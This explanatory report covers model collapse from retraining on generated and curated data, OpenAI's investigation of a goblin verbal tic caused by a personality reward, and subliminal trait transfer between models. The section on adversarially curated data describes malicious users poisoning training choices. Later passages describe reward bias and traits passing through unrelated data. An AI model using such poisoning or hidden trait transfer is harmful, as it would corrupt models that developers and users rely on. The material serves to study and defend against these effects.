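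When a model is retrained only on curated data, it can end up producing any one of its outputs exclusively. Once an output dominates and users' preferences are close to its features, the output and the preferences reinforce each other until the model produces nothing else. With fixed preferences, the model always converges on the output with the highest reward, but when preferences shift with the model's outputs, an early lead can decide which output it converges on. The proof of this reinforcement covers only an output that already has more than three-quarters of the probability. It would not apply to joke A at 0.50, though it might apply to the collapsed model that tells A 98% of the time.

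If the share of original data is large enough, the model and its users instead approach a single end point that doesn't depend on where they started. Wei and colleagues also give a method for choosing the original data and its share so that the end point keeps a required level of variety at the lowest cost. They tested their results on image generators and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

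### Users who choose badly on purpose

A rival company could sabotage a model by paying people to pick bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses selection by a mixture of ordinary users and malicious ones, who choose according to a different reward function. The average of e^reward, using the ordinary users' reward function, still rises if the malicious users' scores are positively correlated with the ordinary users' scores. Users who click at random only slow the improvement. If the correlation is negative, the average may instead fall or fluctuate.

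For example, suppose ordinary users give the good jokes a score of 1 and D a score of 0, while malicious users do the reverse. With a large K, D becomes more common in the first round if malicious users make more than about 29% of the choices. They don't need a majority because D starts out rare, so each malicious choice raises its share by a large factor.

Original data alone doesn't restore the guarantee. With a negative correlation, the lower limit that Wei and Zhang prove for the average is below the level of the original data, so the model could end up worse than if it had never used the choices. In the earlier results, enough original data made the outcome stable, but a stable outcome can still be bad. A developer who trains on public choices therefore also needs to look for suspicious accounts.

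### Models that train on each other's outputs

A company doesn't control the other models whose outputs reach its training data, or the people who select those outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and outputs chosen by people. Some of the generated data comes from the other model. If both models use enough real data, the pair settles at one stable point. The analysis assumes smooth losses with a single best solution, which real neural networks don't have, but experiments without this assumption gave similar results.

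More human selection improves a single model's match with its users' preferences, but it can worsen the match when two models train on each other's outputs. For example, if an image generator's users favour dramatic pictures, a captioning model trained on those pictures starts to write dramatic captions. The image generator then trains on the captions and gets worse at plain requests. Increasing the share of selected pictures strengthens both the direct benefit and this indirect harm, and the harm can exceed the benefit. A company that tests the effect of selection only on its own model in isolation would miss this.

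## How much generated data a training set can contain

Retraining on generated data can change a model even when nobody selects the outputs, because each training set is a finite sample. The damage depends on the share of generated data, whether the developer keeps the original data, and how much new original data the developer adds in each round. Original data, also called real data, comes from the source that the model should imitate, usually people.

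### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a developer models adults' heights with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has two adjustable numbers, the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The developer fits the curve to n measured heights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. These are the sample's average and the average squared distance from that average.

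This variance tends to come out slightly too small. Distances from the true mean would give the right answer on average, but the developer doesn't know the true mean and has to measure from the sample's own average, which fits the sample more closely. The shortfall is the squared gap between the two means, and its expected value is the true variance σ² divided by n:

expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

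If the developer draws n new heights from the fitted curve, fits another curve to them and continues in this way, the same factor applies each time:

expected variance after t generations = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 heights per generation, 1% of the variance disappears each time, so about 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. With 10,000 heights per generation, 99% would be left.

The mean also moves by a random step in every generation, and the expected square of that step is the current variance divided by n. After 100 generations of 100 heights, the expected squared distance from the original mean is 63% of the original variance, exactly the share that the curve has lost. The model eventually produces the same height every time, just as the four-joke model eventually produces only one joke.

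Statisticians often correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still falls to zero with probability one, because the random errors multiply across generations. A variance that halves in one generation and grows by half in the next ends up at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its starting value, although the two factors average 1. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. With 100 heights per generation and the correction, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. Without the correction, it has about 13%.

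Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error in this process, the main one being finite samples. The second is that the model may be unable to represent the data accurately. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and toddlers gives a high probability to heights between the two groups, which hardly anyone has. With unlimited samples and perfect training, this error would occur only once, because the next curve would be fitted to data that already follow a bell curve. The third is imperfect training, which may lead to a worse solution than the best available even with unlimited data. These errors also interact, since a more flexible model can represent the data better but can also copy the accidents of a particular sample more closely.

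### The first experiments

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. They then gave the fine-tuned model each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned a new model on this dataset, had it write the next one, and continued for nine generations.

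In one version of the experiment, the later models trained on no original articles. They lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" but still predicted the articles far better than the model had before any fine-tuning. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. Without original data, the later models' output narrowed towards text that the first model rated highly probable, but it also contained new errors that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the models' perplexity.

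The experiment's software generated text by beam search, which follows several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. This favours typical text in every generation, whereas random sampling would have preserved the model's own proportions on average. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of beam search from loss by chance.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, examined this preference for typical outputs separately, using image generators. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits, then trained each later generation from scratch in one of three ways:

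- on generated images alone
- on generated images plus the original set
- on generated images plus new real images in each generation

Training on generated images alone reduced both quality and variety. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first generated faces became more obvious with each generation. Setting the generators to produce more typical images preserved quality but made variety fall faster.

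Keeping the original faces slowed the decline but didn't stop it, even though the researchers also kept the generated images from all earlier generations. Adding enough new real images could stop it, and the models then settled at a quality that didn't depend on how good the first model was. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes model collapse as generally irreversible, but this result suggests that a poor model need not ruin its successors if enough real data keeps being added.

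### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example and in the Wikipedia experiment without original articles, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that new text on the web is instead added to the old. They compared the two cases by pretraining small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the original set contained. The researchers then either discarded all earlier stories or added the new ones to them.

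When newly generated stories replaced the old ones in the training set, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. Adding the new stories to the old ones instead produced models that did as well as the first model or better, although only a fifth of the training set was original by the fifth generation. The larger training set explains only part of the difference, because models trained only on new stories still got worse, though more slowly, when they had enough of them to match the size of the accumulated set.

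GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the original stories, so these models weren't trained on any human text. Collapse in this experiment meant moving away from the original stories, whoever wrote them, so the result can't show whether a model trained on such stories would write as well as one trained on human text.

The researchers explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation estimates the weights from data whose labels came from the previous estimate plus random noise. If E is the first generation's error, the expected error after n generations is:

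replacement: E × n
accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With replacement, each generation adds a full new error. With accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/n as far and adds only 1/n² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of E and includes the case where a growing set of generated data replaces the old data.

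| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing set | Accumulation | Original share when accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 1% |
| No end | No limit | No limit | 1.64 | Approaches 0% |

A training set can therefore be 99% generated and still give a usable model, provided that it keeps the original data and the generated data came from a chain that began with that data. In the joke example, if the first training set contains joke C, every later set also contains it, because the developer never discards any data. But if C is missing from the first set, accumulating data can't add it.

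Accumulation also requires ever larger training sets, and it protects some kinds of model better than others. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an older type of image generator on 200,000 photographs of faces, replacement led to nearly identical faces. Accumulation kept the main differences between faces but lost details such as glasses, and the error still rose slowly.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the theory to a wider range of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the original share approaches zero, if the number of samples per generation grows slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs models for which those assumptions don't hold. These models would eventually learn the true distribution from real data alone, but they collapse arbitrarily fast once generated data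 is added. They are artificial, but they show that accumulation does not always prevent collapse.

### Why a small share can still limit progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much less reassuring conclusion from the same kind of regression. They mix real data with data from a source whose weights differ from the true ones. When there are many examples for each weight, the mixture adds this much error:

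extra error ≈ (generated share)² × mismatch

The mismatch is the error of a model trained on unlimited data from the generated source alone. If generated data makes up 50% of the training set, it adds a quarter of the mismatch to the model's error, while 10% adds a hundredth and 1% adds a ten-thousandth. More data doesn't reduce this extra error if the share and the mismatch stay the same, so the total error eventually stops falling. Giving the generated data less weight removes this limit only if the weight shrinks towards zero.

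According to the abstract, as little as 1% of generated data can cause this kind of collapse, but the error added at that share is small. The ordinary error from finite data is roughly the noise variance times the number of weights divided by the number of examples. If the noise variance and the mismatch are both 1, a generated share of 10% adds as much error as remains with 100 real examples per weight. A share of 1% adds as much as remains with 10,000. A small share of generated data may therefore do no visible harm in a small experiment and still limit the accuracy of a much larger one.

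Both regression results are correct, because they make different assumptions about the mismatch between generated and real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that generated data comes from a chain that starts with real data, so a larger original set brings the whole chain closer to the truth. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch fixed while the dataset grows, much as if a developer kept adding text from the same flawed model. Such a developer needs to know whether the source of the generated data is improving as quickly as the model being trained.

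In the same theory, generated data that differs clearly from the real data usually adds more error to a larger model than to a smaller one. This can reverse once the model has more adjustable numbers than training examples, but even then the extra error doesn't disappear. The researchers report that tests with GPT-2 on short stories and with small image networks agreed with the theory.

### Four meanings of collapse

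Researchers disagree partly because they use the term "model collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found it applied to at least four phenomena: error that grows without limit, concentration on one or a few outputs, drift towards uniformly random outputs, and amplification of flaws from earlier models. The second and third are opposites, so a remedy for one could make the other worse.

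Whether a model trained on accumulated data collapses depends on the definition of collapse. By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, the regression model in the table avoids collapse because its error never exceeds 1.64 times the starting value. Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the real data as a failure, so by their definition the same model fails, because its error grows in every generation. Their image generators got worse despite keeping all the old data, but this doesn't refute the theory of accumulation, because a decline over a few generations could still level off later.

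*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating the damage from training on generated data, where performance levels off below that of the first model, and preventing it, where performance never falls below that level. Keeping the original data mitigates the damage, and adding new information, from fresh real data or an outside checker, can prevent it. The paper also proposes a training method that it reports can prevent the damage without new information.

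Repeated learning from generated data can also have useful results. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies simple neural networks that learn from data produced by their predecessors. Its theory predicts that such a chain can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. However, the theory covers linear networks, so it would have to be extended to more realistic ones before anyone could apply it to a language model.

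### How much new real data is enough

In practice, developers usually collect some new real data before training the next model. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that even a very small amount can prevent complete collapse, in which the model gets stuck on a single output. The paper studies exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. In some of these models, one real data point in each round was enough to prevent complete collapse, however many generated points were added.

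A model that avoids complete collapse can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model can tell only two jokes, A and B, which are equally common in real data. In each round, it trains on one real joke and a large number of its own. The formula in *Lost in Retraining* implies that, in the long run, A's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model never settles permanently on one joke, but it can spend many rounds telling almost nothing else. With 100 real jokes in each round, A's probability typically stays within about 3.5 percentage points of one half. Adding more generated jokes makes A's probability change more slowly but doesn't narrow its long-run range, so the model's long-run accuracy depends on the number of real jokes per round rather than their share.

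Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, also prevented collapse in some of these models, but it pulls their parameters towards the values the penalty favours. In another model, which predicts counts, the kind of regularisation the researchers tested did not prevent collapse, but adding one real data point per round did.

Jangjoo and colleagues discard the old data after each round. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, keep it and assume that the developer can't tell real from generated samples. Each round adds a mixture of both to the pool, and the developer fits a bell curve to everything. They prove that the curve converges to the true one exactly when this sum has no upper limit:

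sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch × new batch's share of the pool)

Each term is the share of newly added real data in the pool. Any fixed share above zero meets the condition. If all batches are the same size, the share can also fall towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. For example, it can be 1/ln(t + 2) in round t, which is 22% in round 100 and 7% in round one million. A share of 1/√t falls too fast, and the error never disappears.

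However, convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose the current mean is too high. Generated samples repeat this error, so only the real samples in a new batch pull the mean back. If a fraction r of each batch is real, the squared error from this repetition falls in proportion to 1/N^(2r), where N is the size of the pool. Ordinary sampling error falls in proportion to 1/N. The slower of the two sets the overall rate, which is 1/N^(2r) when r is below 1/2 and 1/N when r is above it.

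| Generated share of each new batch | Growth of the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10^15 times |

In simulations that began with 20 real samples, a pool of one million samples, 90% of them generated, gave an estimate of the mean about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. The pool contained about 100,000 real samples, so a developer who could identify them would have had roughly a thousand times as much useful data. Identifying the real samples helps much less when generated samples are a minority.

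Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The model became better than its first version whenever the new batches included any real images. With 25% generated images, it improved at almost the same rate as a model trained only on real images. With no new real images, it never improved, but it got worse only up to a limit. When the share of generated images was high, the improvement stopped after some rounds, which the theory doesn't predict.

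### Results for diffusion models

A bell curve has two adjustable numbers in one dimension, so it is unclear how far such results apply to neural networks. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyse diffusion models without assuming a particular network design. Each round trains on a mixture of new real data and outputs from the current model, and discards the older data. If r is the real share, an error made m rounds ago has its weight in the current divergence multiplied by:

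(1 − r)^(2m)

With 10% real data, an error from ten rounds ago still has about 12% of its original weight, compared with less than a millionth with 50%. The total error also depends on the new errors from each round of training. If those never fall below some minimum size, the model can't converge to the real distribution. As a rough comparison, if every round added the same error, the weighted total would level off at 5.3 times one round's error with 10% real data and 1.3 times with 50%.

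The theorem requires the errors to be small and their total over all rounds to be finite. The number of samples needed to make them small enough may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a test with ten-dimensional data and 10% real samples, the model's outputs spread further apart over 20 generations, which a developer who checks only for falling variety would miss.

Alemohammad and colleagues used simulations with bell curves to look for the amount of generated data that starts to do harm. Each round combined new real samples with samples from the previous model. Unbiased generated samples always helped, because they carried information from earlier real data that the developer had discarded. When the model favoured typical samples, generated data helped up to a threshold and did harm beyond it. This threshold, measured as a ratio of generated to real data, was lower when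 the preference was stronger or when there was more real data. Even a slight preference eventually stopped a larger dataset from improving the model. This agrees with the limit that Dohmatob and colleagues found, since more samples can't remove the mismatch between real data and a source that favours typical outputs.

### Which results apply to large models

The results rest on different assumptions, which the table lists. "New real data" means data that arrives after the first round.

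| Source | Old data | New real data | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded | None | Variance falls to zero | Bell curve |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept | None | Error stays within 1.64 times its starting value | Linear regression |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixed training set | Does not apply | Error stops falling as data grows | Regression with a fixed mismatch |
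| Jangjoo and colleagues | Discarded | One point per round | No complete collapse in some models | Simple statistical models |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | A share that may slowly vanish | Convergence to the truth | Bell curve |
| Khelifa and colleagues | Discarded | A fixed share | Old errors fade | Diffusion models with small errors |

The mechanisms probably apply to large language models better than the numbers do. A large language model also loses rare material that is missing from its training set, and original text also dilutes the errors of generated text. But the constants and thresholds come from models with few parameters or from strong assumptions. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. A developer can't use any of these theorems to determine whether 20% or 40% generated text is best for pretraining.

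Real projects also carry less risk than the experiments, because developers rarely train a model only on random outputs from its immediate predecessor. They select the outputs, often take them from a stronger model, and keep enlarging their datasets. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. But the theories mostly assume unbiased samples, and post-trained models favour familiar answers, so the theories may understate how much variety is lost by training on those models' outputs.

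### Working rules

These results support some rules for a developer who wants to use generated data without a reliable way to select it.

1. Keep the original data and add generated data to it. Discarding the original is the riskiest choice in both theory and experiment.
2. Record the amount of new real data in each round as well as its share. Ten per cent of a billion documents contains far more information about rare cases than ten per cent of a thousand.
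3. If real and generated material can't be told apart, try to keep the generated share of each new batch below half. This threshold comes from bell curves, so treat it as a warning level and not as a safe limit.
4. Choose the share by experiment. Train small models with, for example, 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% generated text, and give every model the same original text. Otherwise the models with more generated text would also have less original text. Because extra text means longer training, include a model that repeats original text to make up the same length.
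5. Repeat the most promising trial with twice as much data at the same generated share. If the error stops falling while it continues to fall for a model trained only on real data, the generated data has probably become the limit.
6. Generate without settings that favour typical outputs if the data is meant to preserve the original proportions. Xie and Hu warn that low temperatures and filters that keep only the most probable tokens remove rare material before the next model can learn it.

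Xie and Hu recommend monitoring the probability of the most common tokens, the entropy of the output and the number of distinct word sequences. Developers should test accuracy on rare names and subjects separately because it tends to fall early, when the overall average may still look good. They should also measure how well each model predicts real text that no version has trained on, and check for new errors and unusually scattered outputs as well as repetition.

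All these measurements should compare each new version with the first one as well as the one before it, using the same prompts and settings. A loss of 1% between neighbouring versions could easily be mistaken for noise, but in the bell-curve example it compounds to 63% over 100 generations. The developer can decide in advance how large a decline is acceptable, and keep earlier models and datasets so that they can withdraw and rebuild a version that exceeds the limit.

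## Finding the cause of a habit that spreads between model versions

Comparing a new version with earlier ones can show that a habit is growing, but not where it comes from. The source may be a reward, the examples in the training set or a system prompt. OpenAI traced one such habit, the overuse of goblins in its models' metaphors, and published the investigation in April 2026.

### The goblin investigation

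After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming at the time. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

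Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

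The prompt explained part of this difference, but not why the habit had grown from version to version. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for a Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

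Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that the goblins simply came from easier tasks. But the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful overall, and the reward may have favoured that style rather than the goblins themselves. Training would make goblins more common in either case, because it raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring output.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the share of outputs mentioning goblins rose from 5% to 10% with the prompt, for instance, it might rise from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. The same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so a change that makes a word more likely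 under one prompt can also make it more likely under another.

Finally, a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also showed that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

### How much of the loop OpenAI measured

OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread through a loop of five steps. The table separates the company's measurements from its inferences.

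| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward to do this | Known |
| 2. Some high-scoring outputs contain a distinctive word | Comparison of outputs with and without creature words | Measured |
| 3. The word becomes more common in outputs during training | Counts with and without the Nerdy prompt | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| 4. Model outputs become examples for fine-tuning | Creature words in GPT-5.5's examples | Presence measured, route inferred |
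| 5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the word | More goblins in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 | Rise measured, cause inferred |

The account doesn't describe any run in which OpenAI trained the same model without the reward or without the affected examples. This matters little for step 3, because the reward favoured the words and their use then increased. The evidence for step 5 is weaker. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in the product, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Copying from the examples could explain this, but so could a reward still active in GPT-5.5's own training.

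### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Retiring it removed the prompt that triggered most of these mentions but did not change the model's weights. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creature words, so that reinforcement learning would no longer strengthen the habit. It also filtered examples containing those words out of the training data, so that new models wouldn't copy them.

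GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. When employees noticed goblins in early tests of the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. An instruction like this hides a habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction. The company had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day by restoring the previous version, but that would not have worked here because the previous version had the habit too.

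### Do habits usually grow?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether other habits grow, as in the goblin case, once a model's outputs enter its successors' training data, and found that growth was rare. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They used models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, general misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

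In each run, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. They had this seed model write new examples, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process. Only the examples carried over from one cycle to the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as growth if the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth on.

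Most traits faded or held steady. The trait grew in 12 of the 270 runs (about 4%) in which the models wrote documents instead of chat answers. In the chat experiments, superstitious optimism grew with 24 examples for the seed model and 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but with 26 examples for the seed model it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. Bliss stayed roughly constant with larger sets of 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

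Chance probably accounts for much of a trait's growth when the training set is small. If a fifth of a model's outputs show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and the next model copies the error. In a sample of 1,000, the typical error is about 1 point. Roe and colleagues reran four cases of growth from the chat experiments ten times each, with the same seed model but new random draws. Sycophancy grew again in five of the ten runs and superstitious optimism in none. When they retrained the seed model as well, none of the original increases came back. Growth in the document experiments was more robust and persisted under several changes to the training settings.

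Preference training was the exception. The researchers ran DPO with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, and sometimes became extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model. Plain fine-tuning on examples didn't produce the same growth even when each cycle continued from the last, so growth seems to need both a constant push in one direction and a model that keeps the effects of earlier pushes.

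Such pushes compound, much as they do when users repeatedly select a model's training data. Suppose a habit starts out in 1% of answers and each round of training doubles its odds. If every round builds on the one before, the habit appears in 56% of answers after seven rounds. If the developer instead applies the same push to the original model each time, the habit never appears in more than 2%.

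When a habit grew, the outputs usually got worse as well. One model trained for superstitious optimism ended up writing little except lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. The damage was subtler under DPO. Answers stayed mostly coherent, but their sentences became much shorter. The answers also became more varied at first, so a test for mode collapse would not have detected the problem.

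These results suggest that reusing outputs preserved the goblin habit and that the reward made it more frequent. But they come from small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and may not hold for commercial models. Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2's political bias did grow as the model trained on its own articles.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

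Searching for "goblin" works only if the training examples contain the word. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) follows the same design. The researchers use a system prompt to tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that refers to the trait. They fine-tune the student, another copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it about its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than before fine-tuning, although it was never given the teacher's prompt.

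The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the outputs of a teacher model that favoured wolves, and the share of the Qwen model's answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to the model's internal calculations. The cat prompt affects the teacher in much the same way. It makes the teacher more likely to name cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, in a way specific to that model. Fine-tuning trains the student to match those numbers. The student does this partly by learning a similar vector, which also makes it more likely to name cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's calculations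 but kept the prompt, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

This would explain why the teacher and student must usually share an origin. A student with a different origin represents cats and numbers differently, so matching the teacher's numbers doesn't give it the cat vector. In one test, steering OLMo 3 with its own vectors for several traits made it worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had produced under the same traits.

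The effect is also fragile. The experiments on open models used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The wolf student, trained with Qwen's default prompt, named wolves only 12.9% of the time when the researchers tested it with an empty one. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. But they note that the original experiments found strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

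Skills can pass this way as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student whose accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a more skilled teacher. Sometimes only part of a trait passes. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked students which animal they loved. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of a teacher told to hate cats did so in 39%, so they had mainly picked up the topic. The teacher's attitude made a big difference with the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

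The students had trained only on numbers, but when Amjith and colleagues used the cat students to process prompts for an image generator, the generator drew more cats. Students that had learned a colour barely changed the generator's colours. The researchers could still identify the trait of nearly every student by translating the change in its weights into words. This suggests a way to find traits that don't appear in the outputs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes averaging the weight changes from training on several datasets. Changes specific to one dataset tend to cancel out, leaving a trait that all the datasets carry.

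OpenAI's examples explicitly mentioned goblins, so ordinary copying is enough to explain their effect. But because of subliminal learning, deleting every example that contains the word "goblin" might not always remove the habit, particularly if the examples came from a model closely related to the one being trained.

### What to count

A developer needs regular counts from before the habit appeared. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define two useful rates:

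incidence = responses containing the pattern / all responses
unwarranted incidence = responses where the pattern is out of place / all responses

Suppose 40 of 10,000 responses mention goblins, and 10 of those are about fantasy games. The incidence is 0.40%, and the unwarranted incidence, which counts only out-of-place mentions, is 0.30%. For frogs, the unwarranted incidence might be close to zero. People have to judge which mentions are out of place, so it takes less work to count every mention and judge only a sample.

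Wu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, date, system prompt and settings with each count. The date matters because a company can change a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did in September 2026. Developers should also record the length of answers, since any word is more likely to appear in a longer one, and keep final answers separate from written reasoning.

Live traffic shows what users see, but a fixed set of prompts is better for comparing versions because the tasks stay the same. For example, newer models swear more, and TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports a study that found they do so mostly when stuck. A rise in swearing could therefore reflect harder tasks rather than a reward for swearing.

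OpenAI checked for mentions of goblins because an employee had happened to notice some. To find habits that nobody has noticed, a developer can compare the frequency of every word between model versions. Testing 50,000 words with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 by chance, so the developer should test the flagged words again on a second sample.

### Comparisons that locate the cause

Once a habit has turned up, these comparisons can narrow down its source.

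1. Compare settings. For each personality, product and language, divide its share of the mentions by its share of the responses. A ratio far above 1 shows where to look first.
2. Score pairs that differ only in the habit. Replace "filthy little goblins" with "filthy little things", leave the rest of the answer alone, and score both versions with every reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses GPT-4o to make minimal rewrites of this kind. The same test could show whether the Nerdy reward favoured goblins or playfulness in general.
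3. Count the habit at several points in training, with and without the prompt to which the suspected reward applies. Track an independent measure of quality as well. When *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased a reward towards certain words, that reward kept climbing while an unbiased one stalled or fell. A bias towards a certain tone had no such effect on one of the two datasets, and a bias towards a certain format had none on the other, possibly because the favoured behaviour was rare in those kinds of task. A biased reward may therefore do no harm until a new prompt makes the behaviour common.
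4. Search the training examples for the habit and record which model wrote each one.
5. Train four small models, with and without the suspected reward and with and without the affected examples, and keep everything else the same. Repeat each run with new random draws, since much of the growth that Roe and colleagues saw disappeared on repetition.

The fifth comparison is the most expensive but the only one that tests the causes directly. If the habit disappears whenever the reward is absent, the examples aren't enough to sustain it. If it appears with either the reward or the examples alone, the developer has to deal with both.

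### When to remove a reward and when to filter data

If the rewritten pairs show that a reward favours the habit, the developer should remove or repair that reward before the next round of reinforcement learning. Repair makes sense when the reward is also useful. *RewardExplainer* fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the worse answer contained the misleading feature, which made the models less sensitive to that feature. Penalising the word "goblin" is riskier, because the model may mention gremlins and pigeons more often instead.

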